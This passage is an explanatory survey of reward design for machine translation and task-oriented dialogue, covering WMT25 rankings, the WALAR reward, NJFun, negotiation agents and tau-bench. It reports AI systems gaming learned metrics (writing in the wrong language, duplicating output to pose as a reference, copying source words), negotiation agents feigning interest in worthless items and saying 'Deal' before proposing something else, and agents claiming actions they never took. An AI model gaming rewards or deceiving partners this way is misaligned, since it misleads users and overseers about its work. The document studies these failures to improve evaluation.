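Reranking is common in competitive translation. *SH at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task* (Shiroma, 2025), for example, uses COMET-22 and a measure of sentence similarity to choose among candidates. Reranking can only return something the model was already fairly likely to write, which limits the damage a bad metric can do. Even picking the best of 1,000 candidates gives a *d* of only about 2.4, whereas reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit.

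But reranking outputs by COMET makes a system look better on COMET than it is, so COMET can't then be used to judge the result. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, which relies on automatic scores, warns of this problem.

### The WMT25 ranking

The final results appeared in November 2025 in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), which compared the automatic ranking with human evaluation for 16 language pairs. For most pairs, the automatic ranking averaged up to five scores: MetricX-24, xCOMET, CometKiwi, and grades from two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A. Rescaling gave the best system a rank of 1.0 and the worst a rank equal to the number of systems.

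Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system from the Chinese company Tencent, received 1.0 for every pair but one. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), published in September, already claimed first place at WMT25 for Tencent's models. Human raters generally placed the system lower. In the table, human scores run from 0 to 100, and a range of places means the differences were not statistically significant. The human translation counts as an entry.

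| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human score | Place | Best machine system: human score | Automatic rank of that system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 1–4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 79.4 | 4.4 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 2–4 | Algharb: 88.4 | 4.2 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 83.4 | 4.4 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 77.6 | 1.8 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 85.8 | 2.5 |
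| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 | GPT-4.1: 77.0 | 6.7 |

Kocmi and colleagues describe the system's results in human evaluation as considerably lower than those of the top-rated systems. That is fair for Icelandic and Japanese, but in 13 of the 16 language pairs its range of ranks started at sixth or better, and in 10 pairs it was the best open system with up to 20 billion parameters. The system was therefore good, but the automatic ranking placed it too high.

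Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how they trained it. The reward was

$$r = 0.2\,\text{BLEU} + 0.4\,\text{XCOMET} + 0.4\,\text{DeepSeek}$$

where the last term is a grade from the language model DeepSeek-V3. The system also produced five candidate translations of each text, and a second model, trained on the same reward, selected one or combined them into a new translation.

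Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this reward may explain the gap between the two rankings. The reward used a larger version of the xCOMET model in the automatic ranking, along with grades from DeepSeek, obtained with the same method that the organisers used with GPT-4.1 and Command A. Three of the five scores in the automatic ranking were therefore closely related to parts of the reward. Other systems also ranked lower in the human ranking than in the automatic one, and at least some of them had used metrics in training or reranking.

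The explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody compared the same system with and without the reward. Zheng and colleagues report only automatic scores and treat high grades from GPT-4.1 as evidence that the translations match human preferences. They combined several metrics to avoid the known weaknesses of optimising just one. This can help if the metrics make different mistakes, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

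Egyptian Arabic is an example of a shared mistake. Of the systems that people rated, the four with the best automatic ranks all received human scores below 4. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for the Egyptian variety. The input to quality estimation metrics usually doesn't specify which language the user wanted. GPT-4.1's instructions named the target language, but it still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations an average of 75 out of 100.

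The human ratings should also be read with some caution. When raters scored the same texts, their scores had an average correlation of 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.28 for Japanese, so the collapse in Arabic is much better established than the fall to eighth place or lower in Japanese.

Alibaba's Algharb used metric-guided methods and still came first for Chinese in the human ranking. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025*, attribute its performance partly to reinforcement learning on preferences and a form of MBR decoding that also checks which source words the translation accounts for. But Algharb was also one of the four systems that scored below 4 in Egyptian Arabic.

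In 2025, the organisers used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation. The 2026 findings paper, cited in *Hy-MT3*, is subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale". In the accompanying metrics contest, WMT made references optional and built them from machine translations that people had edited or a program had selected. Such references could favour systems that resemble the original machine translator, so their quality will matter to any metric that uses them.

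### Good scores for the wrong language

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) show in more detail how training exploits a learned metric. They wanted to improve translation between about 100 languages, many with few human translations to learn from, so they used MetricX, run without reference translations, as the reward.

Their test sentence was an English statement about making gymnastics safe, to be translated into Chinese. On a scale from −25 to 0, MetricX gave −2.36 to a translation into Korean and −3.08 to an English paraphrase, so it treated neither as a serious failure. A Chinese translation with an invented extra clause scored −2.05. Liu and colleagues also report that quality estimation gives a perfect score to a copy of the source. Not every metric has this weakness. When Kocmi and colleagues tested CometKiwi, copied source text scored 0.23 on average and human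 translations 0.55.

These faults matter little as long as systems rarely write in the wrong language. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX by reinforcement learning on MetricX alone, the share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. The model already produced some of these translations before training, so there were examples to reinforce.

A much smaller model exploited the metric in a stranger way, by writing its translation twice. MetricX can use a reference, which developers supply by adding it after the translation, so it treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly. The small model did this in every case, but larger models did not.

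Liu and colleagues call their remedy WALAR. It adds two checks to the MetricX score $r_{\text{qe}}$:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ r_{\text{qe}}(x,y) + 20\, r_{\text{wa}}(x,y') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A language identification program makes the first check. The second, $r_{\text{wa}}$, measures how well the words of the source and the translation correspond. Another network finds pairs of words with similar meanings. If there are *A* pairs, *m* words in the source and *n* in the translation, then

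$$r_{\text{wa}} = \frac{2A}{m+n}$$

With 20 words on each side and 18 pairs, this comes to 0.9 and adds a bonus of 18 points to the reward. Adding ten invented words to the end of the translation would reduce the bonus to 14.4, and leaving content out would also reduce it.

The word check gave the model a new way to score well by copying words from the source, because a copied word matches itself perfectly. The language identification program often missed the resulting mix of two languages. Liu and colleagues therefore added another program that finds copied passages and removes them before the word check. In the formula, *y*′ is the text that remains.

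The table shows the effect of each addition. The average human translation was 62 tokens long. spBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU. In the xCOMET scores here, a translation in the wrong language counts as a complete failure.

| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.67% | 83 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
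| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| WALAR | 4.44% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |

In the third row, xCOMET improved while spBLEU fell well below its starting value, because the model was adding unnecessary content. A developer who relied on learned metrics would have chosen this version over WALAR. Liu and colleagues trusted spBLEU when they chose the weight of 20, partly because training had not optimised it and it doesn't depend on how well a neural network handles rare languages. BLEU was a useful independent check on a better metric, even though it had been a poor reward.

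People then compared WALAR's translations with those of the original model. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred WALAR's in 42% of cases, rated the two equal in 34%, and preferred the original's in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. This is good evidence that a repaired learned reward can improve translation, at least where the starting model is weak. The raters did not see the version in the third row, so their ratings don't directly test the word check.

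Two other projects report gains from related methods. A paper on Direct Quality Optimization in *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) used a quality estimation model in place of human preferences, and human evaluation confirmed the improvement. Training a multilingual system on some of its languages also improved the others, which suggests that the system learned something more general than one metric's quirks in one language. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to compare all of a sentence's candidate translations at once, then used it as the reward for GRPO.

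### What a better proxy buys

A learned metric can reward a good translation that shares few words with the reference, and quality estimation allows training on languages with almost no reference translations. A better reward model also raises the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, which plots true quality against the amount of optimization. The gain can be large, as the 61% preference for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries shows.

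The score still doesn't show when quality has passed its peak. Its accuracy also depends on which texts people rated, and translation contests presumably include few outputs in fluent Korean when the request was for Chinese. Training can make such outputs common even if they were rare before, as happened with LLaMAX. Adding ratings of the new outputs would help, but the next round of training might reinforce a different error that the metric misses, much as WALAR's word check encouraged copying.

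The WALAR component that did most to stop wrong-language outputs was a pass/fail test of whether the translation was in the language the user had asked for. A bad translation in the right language still passes, because the test doesn't estimate how much a person would like it. But the model can't make up for failing the test by writing more fluently, because the penalty replaces the entire MetricX score. A task-success reward applies the same kind of test to whether the task was completed.

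## How is a dialogue system trained to complete a task?

Two good replies to the same message may have no words in common, as with the movie invitation in Liu, Lowe and colleagues' study. The result of a conversation is often much easier to judge than its wording. If a caller wants a table for two on Friday at seven, a program can check the restaurant's records for that booking afterwards. This check requires a record of what the caller wanted, but not a reference conversation.

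Recorded conversations also don't fully show what a system should say, because they include a caller's answer to the question asked but not how the same caller would have answered a different one. A system training on a task-success reward can try both questions and learn which leads to more bookings.

### Rewarding a whole conversation

The classic reward for a dialogue system is a bonus for success minus a cost for each turn:

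$$R = B\,S - c\,T$$

Here *S* is 1 if the system completed the task and 0 otherwise, *T* is the number of turns the system took, *B* is the bonus and *c* is the penalty per turn. Suppose *B* is 20 and *c* is 1.

In one dialogue, the system opens with "How can I help?", the caller asks for a table for two on Friday at seven, and the system makes the booking and announces it. That takes two turns, so the reward is 20 − 2 = 18. In another dialogue, the system asks separately for the day, the time and the number of people, reads the details back, and announces the booking. That takes five turns, so the reward is 20 − 5 = 15.

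The short dialogue gets a higher reward if it succeeds, but if the system mistakes "Friday" for "Monday" and books the wrong day, the reward is −2. If the longer dialogue always succeeds, it is better on average when the short one fails in more than 15% of calls. An extra turn is worth taking if it raises the chance of success by more than *c*/*B*, here 5 percentage points. Choosing *B* and *c* therefore means deciding how much of a caller's time a successful booking is worth. If *c* were 5, the longer dialogue's reward would be −5, and a system that could succeed only that way would get a higher reward by hanging up immediately.

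Apart from the penalty for each turn, the system gets no feedback until the conversation ends. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Suppose an untrained system completes 1 task in 100 and trains on groups of eight attempts at the same task. About 92% of the groups will contain no success, and from those the system can learn only to fail in fewer turns.

Even a successful conversation doesn't show which turns contributed to the success. Working this out is called credit assignment. If the system asks for the day twice by mistake and still makes the booking, plain policy gradient makes all its turns more probable, including the repeated question. The error averages out only over many conversations, because the repeated question appears more often in slow or failed ones.

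Training takes many conversations, which is expensive if a person has to take part in each. Most researchers instead use a user simulator, a program that plays the human side. It may follow hand-written rules, imitate recorded conversations or, in recent work, use a language model instructed on who the customer is and what they want. A simulator can hold thousands of conversations overnight, but the system learns what works on the simulator, which may not work with people.

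### An early test with real callers

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes how NJFun, a telephone service for finding things to do in New Jersey, was trained on calls from real people. The designers kept the problem small enough for a few hundred calls. The service needed three pieces of information from each caller: the type of activity, the place and the time of day. The designers wrote all the prompts and left only two kinds of decision to training: whether to ask an open or a restricted question, and whether to confirm the speech recogniser's output with the caller.

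Seven features, such as the recogniser's confidence, summarised each point in a call. They gave 62 possible states, and in 42 of those the system could choose between two actions. That still left 2⁴² possible policies, about 4.4 trillion.

NJFun's training data came from 311 complete calls, in which 54 AT&T employees each tried up to six tasks while the system made its choices at random. The reward was 1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the task description, and −1 otherwise, with no penalty per turn.

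From these calls, Singh and colleagues estimated the probability *P* that an action *a* in state *s* would lead to each next state *s*′. They then calculated the value of every action:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the average value of the best action available in the next state. The system receives a reward only at the end of a call, so earlier values are calculated backwards from there. If success earns +1 and failure earns −1, a state from which 80% of calls succeed is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is one solution to credit assignment, because a question gets credit for the states it usually leads to, even if some calls containing it failed.

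The resulting policy began with an open question, switched to more restricted ones when it had to ask again, and confirmed mainly when the recogniser's confidence was low. In 124 calls from 21 new people, it completed 64% of tasks, compared with 52% for the random choices. The difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.059), but a related measure that gave partial credit improved significantly (p = 0.029). Callers' ratings of the service did not change significantly.

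The gain came from people who had already used the service. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on callers' third to sixth tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on their first two, though that fall could be due to chance. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy was slightly tuned to experienced callers, since each person in the training group had attempted several tasks.

The policy also did worse than its predicted average reward of 0.534, which is equivalent to completing 77% of tasks. Some of the shortfall is probably regressional Goodhart, since the search picked the best of trillions of policies using estimates from only 311 calls.

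Singh and colleagues compared the learned policy with five standard designs by picking out training calls in which the random choices happened to match each design, rather than by putting a hand-designed version into service. All five designs did worse than the learned policy, but each had only 5 to 15 matching calls.

### Learning to negotiate

NJFun could only choose among prompts its designers had written. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a network that wrote every word itself, rewarding it for the deals it reached.

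Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to divide them. Each player has private point values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole collection. Some items are worth something to both players, so they can't both score 10. They exchange messages until one of them signals a deal, and then each separately enters who gets what. If the entries conflict, both score zero. They may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

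Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between paid workers, who reached a deal 80.1% of the time and scored 6.0 on average. The network first learned from these dialogues by likelihood training, predicting each next word from one player's item values and the conversation so far, and then predicting the deal at the end. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily.

Next came reward training. The agent negotiated with a fixed copy of the likelihood-trained model, which served as a user simulator. After each conversation, every word $x_t$ that the agent had written received the credit

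$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r - \mu)$$

where *r* is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, *T* is the length of the dialogue and γ is 0.95. If the agent scores 8 when its average is 6, its last word gets a credit of 2, and a word 20 places earlier gets about 0.72. The discount is a crude form of credit assignment, since it simply assumes that later words mattered more.

Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed because training both sides made the messages diverge from human language. For the same reason, they followed every four reward updates with one likelihood update on the human dialogues. The agent trained on 4,086 simulated conversations in total.

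They also tried planning, which changes how the system chooses a message without changing the network. A likelihood-trained model tends to accept offers, partly because there are fewer ways to word an agreement than a counter-offer, so each wording is more probable. The planner samples 10 candidate messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation after each, and sends the candidate with the highest average score. Suppose accepting an offer would bring 5 points, while a counter-offer brings 8 points in four of its five simulated continuations and no deal, worth 0 points, in the fifth. The counter-offer averages 6.4 points, so the planner sends it.

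### Higher scores against the simulator, fewer deals with people

Lewis and colleagues tested each version against the fixed partner and against people, most of whom did not seem to realise they were talking to a machine. Each pair of scores in the table shows the agent's average first and its partner's second, and conversations without a deal count as zero.

| Agent | Scores with simulator | Deals with simulator | Scores with people | Deals with people |
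|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 5.4, 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1, 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Likelihood with planning | 7.3, 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training with planning | 8.3, 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reward training raised the agent's score against the simulator from 5.4 to 7.1. Its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because it reached fewer deals. It averaged slightly more points per deal, 6.4 instead of 6.2, but would have needed about 7 to make up for the extra failures. The people's average score fell even more, from 5.8 to 5.0.

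With planning added, the reward-trained agent outscored its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2, but only 57.2% of its conversations ended in a deal, and it scored slightly lower than the likelihood model had. The model that used planning without reward training scored highest with human partners, at 5.2.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that reward-trained agents outperform likelihood-trained ones in negotiations with humans. The reward-trained agents did earn more points per deal and score better relative to their partners, but their own average score, which is what the reward measured, was not higher. The deals also became more efficient. With both methods, neither side could have gained without the other losing in 82.4% of the agreed deals with people, up from 66.2%.

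Part of the problem was that the agents often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. This worked on the simulator, which had inherited the likelihood model's tendency to compromise, but people often walked away with nothing rather than give in. The agent with both methods also tended to write "Deal" or "I agree" and then propose something different, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model treated such phrases as a way to get an offer accepted, because in the human dialogues they usually came near the end and rarely led to more haggling.

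The checker had counted the points correctly throughout, but the simulated partner did not negotiate the way people do. A better measure of the deal would not have fixed that. When a system trains with a simulator, its average reward is a proxy for success with people, even if the checker makes no mistakes.

The agents also feigned interest in items that were worthless to them. In one dialogue, an agent with both methods valued two hats at 5 points each and the four books and one ball at nothing. It first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. When the person refused, the agent appeared to compromise by asking for only the hats. It still scored the maximum of 10 points, and the person scored 6.

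Lewis and colleagues describe this as the agent learning to deceive without being designed to. The opening demand did give a false impression of what the agent valued, but the example doesn't show that the network represented its partner's beliefs. The reward is enough to explain the behavior, because it counts only points, and asking for worthless items helps the agent score whenever it makes the partner more likely to accept the next offer. Human players had generally been honest, so likelihood training made such messages unlikely, but a planner can still choose one if its simulated continuations lead to a high score.

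### Checking the records an agent leaves

Current dialogue agents are large language models that can use software tools, for example to look up an order or change a flight. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of such agents in customer service. The agent gets tools and a set of rules, such as an airline's cancellation policy. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent doesn't see.

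When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the state it should now be in. An agent that tells a customer "I've refunded the shoes" without issuing the refund fails, however convincing the message. An agent that refunds the shoes and also cancels the rest of the order fails too. Some tasks add a check that the agent told the customer certain facts, so the reward is

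$$r = r_{\text{database}} \times r_{\text{information}}$$

with each factor either 0 or 1.

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would have only a 41% chance of succeeding four times in a row, which would matter to a company that handles the same request every day.

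In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the customer sometimes has to act as well. For example, a simulated customer with a mock phone that has 30 functions may have no mobile data, and the agent must talk them through steps such as turning off airplane mode. The checker then tests whether the service works. GPT-4.1, a leading model at the time, solved 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks but only 34% of these telecom tasks. Its telecom score rose by 18 points when it could operate the customer's phone itself, so guiding someone else accounted for much of the difficulty.

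Barres and colleagues also read transcripts to check the simulated customer for errors. It made errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Most were harmless, but they made the task impossible to complete in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. An agent in training would get no reward for those conversations even if it had handled them well. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the mock phone, which limits what the simulated customer can do.

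Later tests have extended the same approach. τ³-Bench, released in March 2026, added voice calls and searches through company documents. Sierra, which makes the series, also corrected some existing tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) describes 555 tasks in customer-management software, with checks that can cover both the records the agent should change and those it should leave alone. Sixteen systems completed between 64% and 84% of the tasks. Microsoft's ThinkingBox also grades the records an agent leaves behind. It tests whether the agent can succeed twenty times in a row, according to *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026).

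A working service has no stored correct state to compare with, so companies often have a language model judge the transcript instead. The two methods can give very different results. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), such a judge's verdicts matched τ²-bench's own scoring on only 56.2% of conversations.

### Training agents with simulated customers

A check on the final records can also serve as a reward, as Jaloza (2026) describes in *ThinkingBox*. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used τ-bench this way to train three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They first gave the models about 2,000 example conversations to imitate, then trained them with rewards on 165 retail and airline tasks, with GPT-4o as the customer. The models went through the tasks 25 times, making eight attempts at each task per pass. That comes to about 33,000 conversations, over 100 times as many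 as NJFun had.

The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, with no reward for intermediate steps. Zhao and colleagues dropped the requirement to tell the customer certain facts because it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent could therefore earn the full reward by making the right database changes, even if it never answered a customer's question about what was in stock.

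The table shows the success rates of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, on τ²-bench.

| Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| Example conversations | 58.2% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| Task-success reward | 61.6% | 41.0% | 28.1% |
| Examples, then reward | 67.3% | 45.4% | 28.3% |

Training with the reward alone worked better than training on the examples alone in all three areas, and combining the two worked best. Training could start with the reward because Qwen3 could already hold a conversation and use tools, unlike the untrained models that Ranzato and colleagues had failed to train this way.

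The retail and airline tests cover revised versions of areas the model had trained on, so telecom is the better test of whether it learned something general. Imitation lowered the telecom score by 5.5 points, but reward training then raised it to 3.5 points above where it started. The overall gains were much larger in retail (17 points) and airline (22 points).

Zhao and colleagues used a different simulator, GPT-4.1, for testing, but did not test with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines how much this omission matters by having people replace the simulated customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent and reward.

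Real customers probably give less complete information than simulated ones. To imitate this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, randomly replaced sentences in the simulated customer's replies with a note that they were inaudible. They trained small Qwen3.5 models with GRPO on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model, tested with every sentence audible and with 40% of sentences replaced.

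| Customer in training | Retail, clear | Retail, masked | Bookings, clear | Bookings, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Clear | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with clear customers improved every score, including those with masked customers. Training with masked customers did not prepare the agent for them any better, and on the retail tasks it lost most of the gain with clear customers. Telling the agent to ask more questions did not help either. In the booking tasks, this instruction made it ask five times as often after a masked reply, but its success rate hardly changed. Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent struggled to recognise which detail was still missing.

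*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes how rewarding useful steps along the way can backfire. Suppose looking up a customer's booking earns 0.3. If the conversation later fails, the penalty for failure can outweigh that bonus, and training makes a necessary look-up less likely. The paper proposes rewarding only the steps that distinguish successful conversations from failed ones. Look-ups happen in both, so they earn no reward of their own.

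Bao and colleagues kept the final reward but let credit vary between turns. Ordinary GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, whether the agent asks for a missing date or repeats a failed search. In their method, STAGPO, the agent writes a hidden note before each action, recording what the task requires, what is missing and what its recent tool calls returned. A program uses these notes to find turns in different attempts where the agent was in the same situation. It then adjusts each turn's credit according to whether that attempt ended better or worse than the others in the group.

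Suppose four attempts reach a point where the date is missing, and only one of them goes on to succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so the turn in the successful attempt gains 0.75 and the turns in the failed attempts lose 0.25 each. If three of the four had succeeded, the one failure would have lost 0.75. The agent thus gets less blame for failing where failure was likely anyway. (The full method also rescales these differences and favours faster success.)

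With 40% of sentences masked in both training and testing, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 81.5% of bookings when trained with STAGPO and 74.8% with GRPO. A 2-billion-parameter model completed 76.8% with STAGPO and 72.0% with GRPO. When the smaller model had the same preliminary training and wrote the same notes, but received ordinary GRPO credit, it completed only 60.1%. The improvement therefore came from the grouping, not the notes themselves. On the retail tasks, the larger model gained only 3.5 points from STAGPO, which means little with a few dozen test tasks.

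Bao and colleagues also observed that trained agents sometimes acted without first confirming with the customer, which the reward did not penalise.

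## What do direct comparisons of reference rewards and task rewards show?

The dialogue experiments compared success rewards with likelihood training, random choices or no further training. None also trained the same system on a reference score such as BLEU, so they can't show how much the choice of reward matters. Experiments in translation, programming and image description come closer to showing this.

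### Translating questions for a database

In *Response-based Learning for Grounded Machine Translation*, Riezler, Simianer and Haas (2014) trained a system to translate German questions about US geography into English. A semantic parser then turned each translation into a database query. A translation succeeded if the query returned the same answer as the original English question.

One of their examples is "Name prominent elevations in the USA". The German version uses the word "Erhebungen", which can mean elevations or surveys, and an online translator turned the question into "Give prominent surveys in the US". That translation fails, whereas "Give prominent heights in the US" gets the right answer. BLEU would give both the same score, because neither "surveys" nor "heights" appears in the original English question.

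As in other statistical systems, each candidate's score *s* was a weighted sum of features, such as which English phrase the system had chosen for a German word. If φ(*x*, *y*) lists the features of a translation *y* of question *x*, and *w* lists their weights, each training step changed the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big[\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)\big]$$

Here $y^+$ is a translation to encourage, $y^-$ is one to discourage, and η is the step size. If the two translations differ only in the choice between "heights" and "surveys", the step makes "heights" more likely and "surveys" less likely, and changes nothing else.

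The combined system, Rebol, used both the database and BLEU to pick the two translations from 10,000 candidates:

$$y^+ = \arg\max_{y:\,e(y)=1} \big(s(y) - c(y)\big), \qquad y^- = \arg\max_{y:\,e(y)=0} \big(s(y) + c(y)\big)$$

The checker's verdict *e*(*y*) is 1 if the translation gets the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the cost *c*(*y*) is 1 minus the BLEU score against the original English question. Suppose two candidates succeed, one with a model score of 2.0 and a BLEU score of 0.2, and the other with 1.9 and 0.6. Subtracting the cost from the model score gives 1.2 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the second becomes $y^+$. BLEU helps to choose among successful translations, but a high BLEU score can't make a failed translation $y^+$. If the system's top-ranked translation succeeded, Rebol used it as $y^+$ and kept it as a new reference.

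Riezler and colleagues compared Rebol with three other systems. The baseline, cdec, was trained on general web text and no geography questions. Exec learned only from whether the database returned the correct answer, and Rampion learned only from BLEU. Rebol, Exec and Rampion were trained on 600 geography questions, and the table shows how all four systems did on 280 others. F1 combines the percentage of correct answers among all questions with the percentage among questions the parser could process.

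| System | Training signal | Correct answers | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cdec | none | 163 | 60.82 | 46.53 |
| Exec | task success | 178 | 66.79 | 48.00 |
| Rampion | references | 195 | 72.49 | 56.64 |
| Rebol | both | 211 | 78.15 | 55.66 |

The combination had the highest F1, and all the F1 differences were statistically significant. Rampion's BLEU score was a point higher than Rebol's, but that difference was not significant.

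Task feedback alone did worse than references alone, even at the task itself. A failed translation shows that something was wrong but not what would have worked, while a reference supplies the right words. The references were also unusually reliable here because the parser had learned from all 880 questions, including the test questions, so every original English question led to the right answer. Imitating the references therefore gave Rampion indirect access to task success.

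Riezler and colleagues included the test questions in the parser's training data so that a perfect translation would always count as a success. To check whether this had given Rebol an unfair advantage, they repeated the test with a parser trained on only the 600 training questions. The systems ranked in the same order, with F1 scores of 61.48, 64.07, 65.56 and 68.86. Rebol still did significantly better than task feedback alone, but its lead over Rampion shrank to ten questions and was no longer significant. The weaker parser also failed on many of the original questions, which makes the comparison noisier. The evidence for adding task feedback to references therefore comes mostly from the parser that had seen the test questions.

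The two kinds of training led to different mistakes. Rampion tended to confuse key terms, for example asking for the largest city instead of the largest capital. Rebol more often left a word out, for example turning "how tall is mount mckinley" into "what is mount mckinley". It also got the right answer with "how big are the populations of the states which on texas border", which the parser could handle despite the odd grammar. Nobody rated the translations for human readers, but Riezler and colleagues found both systems' output generally grammatical and credited the BLEU term.

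### Star ratings and clicks at eBay

Customers give less consistent feedback than a geography database, which always gives the same answer to the same query. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used feedback from eBay customers to train a system that translated product titles from English into Spanish.

Customers could give each translated title one to five stars, and the researchers had about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same translations, and their average ratings had almost no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). The experts didn't agree well with each other either (a kappa of 0.12). Customers gave one title, for a mixture of bean seeds, an average of 1.0, while the experts gave it 4.66. The customers may have been rating the product, the picture or their experience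 with the seller.

When Kreutzer and colleagues trained directly on the star ratings, BLEU went from 28.38 to 28.19. It was also 28.19 when they randomly reassigned the ratings to different translations. They then trained a network to predict the ratings and used its predictions as part of the reward. The predicted rating rose, but BLEU hardly changed, because the network overrated translations with serious faults.

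The star ratings were no more useful for choosing which translations to train on. Training on the five-star translations gave a BLEU score of 34.35, compared with 34.16 for a random selection of the same size and 34.47 for all the translations. The system had not previously been trained on product titles, so the improvement came from training on titles, and the ratings added nothing noticeable.

Searches gave a better signal. When a customer typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English, searched for matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. Kreutzer and colleagues collected 164,065 cases in which the customer clicked on one of these titles. They assumed that someone who clicked had found something relevant, and that a good translation would use the customer's own words. For a title *y* of *T* words and a query *q*, they defined

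$$\text{recall}(y,q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{match}(y_t,q)$$

where match is 1 if the query contains the word and 0 otherwise. In their example, a customer searches for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), and the title contains "bicicleta" but calls the lock "cerradura". They give this title 0.5, which is the share of the query's words that the title contains. The formula as printed would give a lower figure, since it divides by the length of the title.

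This reward also counts matching words, with the query as a very short reference, so it penalises synonyms as BLEU does. But the query's words come from someone who was trying to find the product, so favouring "candado" may help other customers, whereas one translator's choice between two synonyms is often arbitrary.

In training, each title word that matched the query earned a reward. This reward alone would have taught the system to write titles containing only query words, so Kreutzer and colleagues combined it with likelihood training on the titles that customers had clicked. The table compares this approach with a BLEU reward that used the same clicked titles as references, all of which were machine translations. TER is the number of edits per 100 words needed to turn the output into the human reference, so lower is better.

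| Training | BLEU | TER | Query words matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on product titles | 28.38 | 57.58 | 45.96% |
| Likelihood | 31.89 | 51.35 | – |
| Likelihood and BLEU reward | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.21% |
| Likelihood and query reward | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.12% |

Training with the query reward produced slightly higher BLEU scores than training with the BLEU reward. Its clearest advantage was in matching query words, which the query reward directly measured. It raised BLEU by about 6 points over the starting system, close to the gain from training on human translations of product titles, so the clicks were a good substitute for human references.

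Kreutzer and colleagues did not test whether the new titles made products easier for customers to find, and nobody rated the translations. In their examples, the new system used customers' usual word for make-up brushes, "brochas", but mistranslated foundation, the make-up, as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation.

### Programs that look right and programs that work

The two kinds of score differ most sharply for computer code. A single wrong character can break a program, while two programs that do the same thing may look completely different. Suppose a programmer wants a function that adds 1 to every number in a list *l*, and the reference solution is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. If each word, number and symbol counts as a token, the BLEU scores of two alternatives are:

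| Program | BLEU | Works? |
|---|---|---|
| `return [i - 1 for i in l]` | 0.66 | no |
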